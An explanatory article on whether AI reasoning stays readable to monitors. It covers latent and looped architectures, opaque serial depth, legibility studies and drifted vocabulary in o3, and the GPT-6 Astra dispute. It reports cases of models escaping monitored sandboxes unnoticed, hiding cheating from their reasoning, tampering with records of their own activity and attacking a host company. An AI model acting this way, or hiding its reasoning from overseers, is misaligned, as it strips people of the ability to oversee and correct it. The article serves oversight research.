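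Comparisons with human thought are inconclusive. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, and some people say they have no inner monologue, but most people find it useful to write things down.

So there is a gap in capacity, but its size is weak evidence of how much a model would gain by giving up text. The gain should be largest on problems where the model has to keep many possibilities open at once, because writing them all out takes a lot of text.

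### Drift and the pull of English

Reinforcement learning that scores only final answers does not correct odd wording. If a model habitually writes "carry" where a person would write "subtract" but still gets its sums right, training makes the whole attempt more probable, including the odd usage. If developers also penalize length, since every token costs money, they reward abbreviations that readers may not know.

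Pretraining on human text, however, pushes models toward readable reasoning, and no comparable collection of continuous thoughts exists for a model to learn from. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes natural language as a strong local optimum, meaning that small departures from it tend to make a model worse, even if some very different notation would be better. Models also have to write emails, essays and code for people, so a model that reasoned in very different terms would have to do extra work to translate.

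Training can also move a model's reasoning away from human language more easily if the model passes its internal states straight to the next step instead of writing tokens. There is nothing in between one token and another, so training can't calculate how a slightly different token would have changed the result. Reinforcement learning has to try out whole attempts, which start close to what the model learned in pretraining. With internal states, training can make small changes in any direction that improves the result, and nothing keeps the states near human language. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, considers this process an especially likely way for a model's representations to become hard to monitor.

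Pretraining's influence on the language models reason in may be weakening. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, say that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but that this may change if developers scale up reasoning training significantly. According to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, companies used to use about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for all later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of its Grok 4 model seemed to imply equal amounts. Computing power is only a rough guide to influence on the language, so these figures show that the pressure away from readable language has grown, but not that models' reasoning has become less readable.

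### Feeding states back and looping layers

The best-known early design for latent reasoning is Meta's Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). It works like this:

1. The model reads the question and computes the internal state at its last layer, as usual.
2. The software doesn't convert that state into a token. It feeds the state itself back in as the next input.
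3. The model runs through all its layers again and produces another state, and the cycle repeats for a set number of steps.
4. The model then switches back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

The researchers started with a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that wrote out its reasoning, and replaced the written steps with continuous ones a stage at a time. (Bai and colleagues removed written steps in a similarly gradual way to teach their small network to multiply.) On school mathematics problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, against 42.9% for the same model with a written chain of thought. On logic puzzles that require searching through many linked statements like "every A is a B", it got 97.0%, against 77.5%. When the researchers made the model stop partway and answer in words, it spread its probabilities over several possible next steps, which suggests that a continuous state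 can keep several branches of a search open. This fits the idea that text is most limiting when there are many possibilities to track.

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, is a less drastic change. It runs a block of layers, feeds the output back into the start of the same block, and repeats this several times before it writes a token. Results from the end of the block can therefore reach its beginning without passing through text, but the model still writes tokens and can produce a chain of thought. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a research model of this kind in 2025. It has eight distinct layers, and during training it ran the middle four an average of 32 times per pass, which made it as deep as a conventional model with 132 layers.

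Both designs make training harder. An ordinary transformer trains efficiently because it can process every token of a training text at once. In a model like Coconut, each continuous step needs the finished state of the one before, so those steps have to run in sequence. Looping largely avoids this, because the model can run each loop on all the tokens together, but each pass takes longer. Training runs rarely last more than six months, so a model with slower passes gets through fewer rounds of training. Repeating the same computation many times can also make training unstable, a problem researchers have known about for 30 years.

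*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* treats the absence of any large-scale neuralese model as evidence that the difficulties are serious. The essay predates the reports about OpenAI's Astra, which weaken this point for looped models but not for models that replace the chain of thought altogether.

Moving reasoning out of text doesn't always hide it from every observer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave models hints about the answer and could tell from their internal states whether they had relied on them, even when the models didn't reason in words. Access to those states mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. But detecting reliance on a hint is a much narrower task than following an argument, and the paper leaves open whether detection would still work after reinforcement learning,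 which might teach a model to disguise that reliance.

### Measuring how long a model can reason unseen

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a design's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it allows a model to do without passing through an interpretable step.

To define it exactly, they treat a model as a circuit, a network of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output. Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so they take the shallowest:

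Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The size of C can grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the model. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between readable points.

Operations that can run at the same time add little to a network's depth, which is the number of operations that must happen in a row. Summing 1,000 numbers takes only ten rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs, all at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The two layers and the output contribute 2, 4 and 3 operations, for a depth of 9.

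Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, so the researchers count the depth of one circuit that works, which gives an upper bound. They did this for Gemma 3, a family of Google models, treating every token as readable. The bound is 4,490 for the version with one billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger has a bound only 2.6 times higher. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 to the larger model's bound.

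Redwood Research uses a variant of the measure that makes designs easy to compare. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

number of layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where D is how many numbers an internal state contains, T is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With internal states of 8,000 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. A simplified model with 60 layers then gives these figures:

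| Design | Layers in a row without a readable token | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, looped four times | 240 | 20,640 |
| 60 layers, 1,000 latent steps in a row | 60,000 | 5,160,000 |

These totals aren't comparable with the Gemma figures, because Redwood Research allows each operation to do more. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Redwood found none with a total above 17,000. Four full loops would take this model past all of them, but a thousand latent steps would take it hundreds of times higher still. Looping only some of the layers adds less. If the middle 20 layers ran four times and the other 40 ran once, the model would be 120 layers deep, twice the original.

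A low figure doesn't guarantee that people can follow a model's reasoning. Redwood counts ordinary tokens as readable even if later training has turned the text into gibberish, so that change wouldn't affect the figure. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in sequence, but not how much it does in parallel or how well it has learned to use each step. Some designs are also hard to score. Text diffusion models such as Google's DiffusionGemma, which revise many tokens at once, look shallow if every draft counts as readable. A model that saved its internal states in a permanent memory and read them back later would have no fixed limit on its depth, since each reading could add more steps to the chain.

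### Whether competition will favour hidden reasoning

Looping can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* This makes it commercially attractive, since many businesses complain about what the best models cost. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* doubts that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if models without it turned out to be much more capable.

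Readable reasoning is useful to companies too. Customers use it to work out why a model ignored their instructions, and developers use it to detect misuse. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

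Developers can also choose to protect readable reasoning, though they give something up by doing so. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it would not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users, because it wanted the model to express its thoughts in unaltered form. Such a rule makes sense because, as Davies and Bearman warn, penalizing particular content in the chain of thought pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do. But the rule covers only how OpenAI trains the text, so a company could follow it fully and still move the reasoning out of the text.

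The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until other methods offer similar insight. This advice is sensible but weak, because the argument from competition is about cases where all else isn't equal and the opaque design is cheaper or better.

The AI Security Institute interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, charities and universities and reviewed the literature for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). The report identifies more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to audit and monitor AI systems. Its main conclusion is that current oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless someone acts. The report uses "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance that a problem becomes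 as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research.

The experts did not agree on whether latent reasoning would become the norm. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, treats it as a possibility that would severely weaken monitoring, whereas models that recognize tests and change their behaviour are already a visible problem. The report also raises concerns about two changes that get less attention: models might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, and developers might keep updating a model's weights between sessions. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, gave "Not great, not terrible" as a personal verdict on present-day oversight.

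Opinion outside the institute was similarly divided. When *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* appeared, a prediction market on whether the first transformative AI systems would mainly use text stood at 47%. The experts broadly expected oversight to get harder, but their views don't support a confident forecast that models will stop reasoning in text.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

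On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique, recurrent depth, had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. Pachocki added that monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more detail later and didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. Davies and Bearman, who followed developments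 through October, note that OpenAI still had not categorically confirmed that it did.

Critics were more alarmed by what might follow Astra than by Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt worried most that OpenAI would scale up the technique until a model reasoned almost entirely in internal states, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's precedent and extend it.

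If Pachocki's figure is right and each pass through Astra is at most twice as deep as a pass through GPT-4, the model would still have to write down much of its long reasoning, as Hashim points out. It would also be very different from a model that takes 1,000 latent steps in a row. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from the figure that Astra runs three or four loops.

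The number is less reassuring given that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years. Redwood Research estimates that just doubling the depth by looping would match years of ordinary growth. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and a newer model with the same number of layers may do far more with them, so a limit on depth doesn't fix how much a model can work out in a single pass.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes explanations of how language models work, thinks it possible that The Information's journalist misunderstood looping or meant some other technique. Reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do, and it doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A model that loops more may need fewer written steps, but so may a bigger model. This is right about any one model, since looping hides no more reasoning than the same depth of ordinary layers would. But looping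 can make it easier for developers to add depth. Adding ordinary layers means training and storing more weights, whereas some looped designs allow the number of loops to vary from one use to the next. Whether Astra's design could take many more loops and still improve is not public.

OpenAI later acknowledged in its documentation for Astra that the model was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones. In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki found that better pretraining and some architectural changes each improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. These findings support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder even if nobody changed the architecture, as well as his critics' claim that architecture matters too. Redwood considers the cause of Astra's decline unclear, though it thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a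 significant part of it.

### Proposals to disclose designs

Outsiders had to guess at the number of loops because OpenAI hadn't published it. Redwood proposes that companies report the depth of their models. Anyone with the details of an architecture can calculate a reasonable bound on its depth before training begins, so a company could use that bound to decide whether to build the model. Monitorability can be tested only once a model exists, and the results depend on which tasks the testers choose.

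Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text
- how faithfully it reflects the model's computation
- how often harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought as well as watching the model's actions

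They chose these from 21 candidates and compared them with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. At least one company had reported each item, but none had reported all of them. The companies mostly ran their own private tests, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat them or compare results between companies.

Disclosure might also make companies more willing to give up some performance to keep their models readable, because published figures would show whether rivals were doing the same. Companies have reasons not to publish raw chains of thought, since competitors could train their own models on them and the text sometimes contains dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing them because developers who expect an audience may be tempted to tidy up the text. Davies and Bearman's proposal would give access only to qualified outsiders.

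Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice such a report is filed with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. But disclosing a problem doesn't oblige a company to fix it. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway, which leads Davies and Bearman to suspect that reputational pressure won't be enough.

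## How readable the written reasoning of current models is

Davies and Bearman want developers to report, among other things, how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind published a method for scoring this in October 2025, and the models it tested did very well. Other findings are more mixed, partly because different tests measure different things and few people see the leading models' raw reasoning text.

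### High scores on hard problems

Emmons and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the rater. To test its scoring, they gradually degraded a clear solution to a chemistry problem. In some copies they made the wording increasingly flowery until only random characters remained, and in others they cut larger and larger parts of the derivation. They adjusted the rater's instructions until its scores matched their own. One example in those instructions is a calculation of the longest side of a right triangle, written as a description of clouds shaped like sums and a bird that sings about its favourite number, 5. It gets two out of four for legibility and two for coverage.

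The researchers then collected reasoning from five models on four sets of difficult problems: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and AIME (competition mathematics). These are the average scores for correct answers, as percentages of full marks:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
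| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No text scored below two out of four for legibility. The lowest-scoring texts were repetitive or convoluted. The rater found no sign of a code, though DeepSeek-R1 sometimes switched into Chinese. Gaps in the reasoning matter more to anyone who wants to check an answer. Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, sometimes gave an answer that did not appear in its reasoning.

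The scores depend somewhat on the rater. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the rater, Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%, but the other results hardly changed. A capable rater may also fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that their scores may overestimate how readable models are outside benchmarks.

### Whether a weaker reader can use the text

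Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested legibility without relying on a rater's opinion. They cut off a strong model's reasoning at many points, gave each fragment to a much weaker model, and recorded how often the weaker model could finish the problem. If the strong model shows its work, the weaker one should do well with only part of it. The test covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate science and the logic puzzles in American law school admissions tests.

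GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, with 81% of its answers correct, but its reasoning was among the least useful to the weaker models. Emmons and colleagues gave the same model a legibility score of 99.7%. The two results are compatible, because terse reasoning can be easy for a strong reader to follow and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most concise models rank lowest for usefulness, but the correlation between accuracy and usefulness across all 12 models was only −0.35, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy, ranked first for usefulness. The test also tends to favour models that write at length, although the ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length.

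### Mixed languages

The best-documented case of a model's reasoning becoming less readable comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a simple format but did not constrain the reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

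To train the released model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the intended language. It tested this reward separately on a smaller model. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. So ordinary reinforcement learning caused drift, and the reward corrected it with little loss of performance, at least for this model and this kind of drift.

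Reasoning that mixes languages is only mildly unreadable, since anyone who knows both languages can follow it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that as reinforcement learning continues, models increasingly reason in the language that dominated their pretraining, even when asked questions in another. This makes the reasoning harder to read for someone who asked in a less common language, but the shift is towards a familiar human language rather than a private one.

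Some newer models still mix languages in their reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, includes a measurement by Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception. About 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context and were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

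### Gibberish that came from the server

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to show much less readable reasoning. Jose had another model, GPT-4o, grade reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for less readable text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78. Much of R1's output was gibberish, but Jose argued that such text was still of some use to models.

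The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), reran the R1 part of the experiment with Jose's own code. The only important change was the company hosting the model. Jose's requests had all gone to a host called Targon, which no longer offered R1, so nostalgebraist used another, Novita. Both runs used the same 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, without the multiple-choice options, and three attempts at each:

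| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions where Targon's output was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. Targon had most likely set the model up badly, which damaged both the model's writing and its reasoning. Nobody could compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1.

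Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that gibberish could still help a model compared with having no text at all, even if clear reasoning would help it more. nostalgebraist agreed and said the rerun hadn't tested this. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using one model to judge another's legibility.

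The episode also shows a weakness in scoring only texts that led to correct answers, as Emmons and colleagues do. In the Targon data, 71% of the most illegible texts led to wrong answers, so this method would have excluded most of them.

### "Illusions", "vantage" and "watchers"

The strangest reasoning that developers have published comes from OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Faulty hosting by another company cannot explain these phrases, because OpenAI ran the model itself.

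Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research has read much of this written reasoning through Apollo's work with OpenAI, and described it in Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 podcast interview. Words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions" are about as rare at the start of reinforcement learning as they were on the web in 2017, but become far more common during training. They appear more often on science questions than in tests of the model's honesty, so the model doesn't seem to use them only to hide misbehaviour.

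Schoen informally estimates that the odd words make sense about a third of the time. "Craft" is one of the easier ones, because the model often writes "let's craft" when it is about to stop reasoning and compose its reply. "Illusions" is harder. It makes most sense where it is close to its English meaning, and it never seems to stand for something unrelated, but Schoen couldn't find a definition that worked everywhere. In one transcript, the model relies on "memory of glimpsed task from vantage of myself", which a reader can nearly understand.

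Some ordinary-looking words also changed their meaning. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study, written with Schoen, of how o3's reasoning developed during training. The model rarely used "watchers" or "scoreboard" at first, but later used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever was grading or overseeing it from outside the task. It also used "Redwood", apparently from Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. Terms like "watchers" look normal in a sentence, so the researchers found them only after extensive reading by hand. They are harder for a human reader to notice than an obviously strange phrase like "disclaim disclaim".

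Evidence on OpenAI's later models is mixed. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of the same vocabulary, but two examples from GPT-5.2 don't, and Schoen describes some newer models' reasoning as much more polished.

### Shorthand, by-product or private code

There are three main explanations for the odd text. It could be useful shorthand, like hurried notes that only their writer can read. It could be a by-product of training that does no harm and no work. Or it could be a private code, in which the words carry information unrelated to their usual meaning. Editing the text and letting the model continue from the edited version would help to separate them:

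| Explanation | If researchers delete the odd text | If they reword it in plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Useful shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| By-product | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Private code | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

The rewording has to preserve the text's apparent meaning, which is difficult when the text appears to mean nothing. Deletion is complicated too, because it leaves the model fewer tokens to compute with, and these may help it whatever their meaning.

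*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, found that rewording a model's reasoning hardly changed its accuracy on most tasks, so the choice of words didn't contain hidden information that helped the model answer. The paper also tested cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer at once. This seldom changed the answer on some tasks, such as school science questions, but often did on algebra word problems. Readable reasoning can therefore be unnecessary for reaching the answer, depending on the task. Both experiments came before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

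Neither experiment settles what the word "illusions" does in o3's reasoning. Testing that requires the raw text and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy. Outsiders generally don't have these for closed models, so the evidence on the odd text is less direct.

In *The unintelligibility is ours*, the blogger 1a3orn looked for signs of an efficient new language in DeepSeek V3.2, an open model. DeepSeek penalized long reasoning when it trained this model, and on long puzzles its reasoning does get more clipped, with missing verbs and spaces. In puzzles about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But these abbreviations used more tokens, because each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, while the same passage took 89 with the words written out.

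1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating how people write when they are in a hurry. A spelling mistake supports this. DeepSeek's models occasionally write a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, an easy mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

This is good evidence about abbreviations in DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't explain o3, whose odd words don't look like anyone's notes. Much of o3's strangest text is probably a by-product of training. It once wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. After the first few copies, the next word is almost certain, so the repeats carry hardly any information. Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that such loops probably aren't useful. Schoen adds that they seem to come almost entirely from the safety training that OpenAI gave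 o3 after its main reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model's vocabulary had drifted a good deal, but the model seldom got stuck in loops.

Schoen favours a mixture of the first two explanations for the drifted vocabulary. Training happens to make certain words more frequent, nothing pushes them back towards standard English, and the model sometimes finds a use for them. The explanation that the words are a private code has the least support. Nobody has found a consistent hidden meaning in them, although one would be hard to find if their meaning depends heavily on context.

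Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree about whether reinforcement learning normally makes a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. nostalgebraist considers OpenAI's models the exception. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models all write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and several of them are more capable than o3. Schoen replies that this proves little, because the developers of those models may have trained the reasoning to look readable, deliberately or not. Anthropic, for instance, accidentally showed its graders the chains of thought of several models during part of their training. nostalgebraist objects that if hidden training can explain away every readable model, no observation could count against Schoen's view.

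That objection is fair, but R1-Zero partly supports Schoen, since DeepSeek published the rewards it used to train the model and the text still became harder to read. R1-Zero also suggests the drift may be modest, because nostalgebraist recalls its reasoning as much easier to read than o3's. Resolving the rest of the dispute would require more developers to describe how they train their models' written reasoning.

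Schoen also argues that tidy reasoning can be a worse sign than messy reasoning. If training has pushed a model to make its reasoning look respectable, the model may leave out whatever would look bad. Schoen cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Fable was the least likely of the models tested to mention in its reasoning that it was cheating. An overseer may therefore learn very little from reasoning that scores high on legibility.

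### Whether the text means what it seems to mean

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make a broader objection in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that models are more accurate when they write tokens before an answer, but deny that this is any reason to read those tokens as a record of reasoning, even when they include human-sounding words like "hmm" and "aha".

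Their main evidence comes from transformers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the step-by-step record of a standard search program called A\*, and the correct path. Since A\* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step the trained model wrote. They found only a loose connection between valid steps and correct paths. They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the search steps for a different one. These models did at least as well as those trained on the right records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed right and swapped records, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern whether or not it made sense.

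Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar in larger models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on worked examples with correct answers, and the models answered questions better when the steps in those examples were wrong. In another study, they trained smaller models on several kinds of reasoning text. DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering text produced the most accurate models, but people rated it the hardest to interpret.

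Emmons and colleagues weren't replying to this paper, but their reason for testing only hard problems partly answers it. If a problem needs more steps in a row than a model can do internally, the intermediate results have to pass through the text. The maze models evidently didn't need their text, because the search steps for one maze don't help solve another. The experiments therefore show that reasoning text can be unnecessary, but they don't show this for models working at the limit of their ability.

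This answer has a gap, since intermediate results could pass through tokens that don't mean what they seem to mean. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the tokens work as additions to the prompt. On this view, the model learns to write them because they make a correct answer more likely, and they needn't be readable. Lanham's rewording result is evidence against this, at least for an older model. Repeating that experiment on current models, with problems they can't solve without written reasoning, would be a much better test than more examples of odd or sensible text.

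Kambhampati and colleagues have better support for their practical advice, which is to check the answer itself. In one of their studies, people judged answers they couldn't verify. Those who saw the reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted the answers more whether or not they were right, and were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

### What most people see

Most users of the leading models never see the raw reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show customers only a summary. Roytburg and colleagues left these companies' closed models out of their comparison for this reason, while Emmons and colleagues could include Gemini because they work at Google.

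Summaries can make reasoning look more orderly and better-tempered than it is. In 2026 researchers extracted raw reasoning from several closed models, using a method the companies have since blocked, and compared it with the official summaries. Schoen describes the summaries as euphemistic. Where a model had written that a task was annoying, the summary might describe the task as an exciting challenge.

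Even when a model's raw reasoning is available, it can be too long for a person to read. According to Cognitive Revolution, when the AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on a hacking task, the reasoning for a single attempt ran to about 100 million tokens. At some point the model apparently got confused, fixed on two real people who had nothing to do with the test, and spent the rest of the attempt trying to attack them. At the usual rate of about three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 5,000 hours to read it all, or more than two years of full-time work.

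## How much current models work out without writing it down

A model that can write 100 million tokens of reasoning also works out a good deal without writing it down. Nobody can read this unwritten reasoning directly, so researchers estimate how much a model can do by making it answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve.

### Timing an immediate answer

Competition mathematics suits this kind of test because the problems take several steps but the answers are short. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that groups digits in threes can write each one as a single token. With written reasoning turned off, the model must do nearly all the work in its internal states before it produces that token.

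The share of correct answers depends heavily on which problems the researchers chose. To get a figure that means something outside one test, they convert it into the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, popularized this approach for software tasks. It takes t, the time a skilled person needs for each task, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

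P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 6 minutes and β is 1, the model should solve 75% of two-minute tasks and 25% of 18-minute ones.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied the method to immediate answers in December 2025, using fairly easy competition problems. Greenblatt estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the figure for leading models had been doubling about every nine months. The human times were rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME entrant would take.

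### From six minutes to forty

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that oversight depended on features of AI models that were likely to erode. It has since tracked those features in new models before their release, and published the results in December in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the features are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

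One of these features is a model's need to write its reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best model tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. For comparison, the AIME allows an average of 12 minutes a problem and the International Mathematical Olympiad allows 90.

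Going from 6 minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, or roughly two years at the pace Greenblatt estimated. Astra came out about nine months after that estimate. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different problems and different ways of estimating human times. A jump by one model also doesn't establish a new trend. The institute treats both figures as estimates of how hard the problems are.

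A student's 40 minutes also doesn't correspond to any particular amount of work inside the model. Students spend some of that time on false starts and copying things out. A model trained on thousands of old competition problems may immediately recognize which trick a new one needs. The number of steps the model can take in a row probably didn't grow nearly sevenfold either. If Pachocki is right that Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, most of the improvement must have come from more computation in each layer, more computation in parallel, or more memorized material.

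The result is evidence only for the mildest of the five versions of the claim about unreadable reasoning, that some reasoning goes unwritten. It doesn't show that Astra reasons in ways people can't follow. The institute graded the problems by how long a student would need, so they all have solutions that people can find and understand. Anyone can ask the model for a solution afterwards and check it line by line, but they still won't know whether the model got its answer that way.

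This matters more for oversight than for mathematics. The less a model writes, the more its overseers have to rely on watching what it does. The institute also tested how well that works by asking models to break out of simulated sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated operations.

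The institute concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Developers have reported similar declines. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. OpenAI reported that agents running on Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, although their written reasoning showed this openly. So a model can be harder to monitor on average while its written reasoning still reveals misbehaviour in some important cases.

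### Why unwritten reasoning is improving

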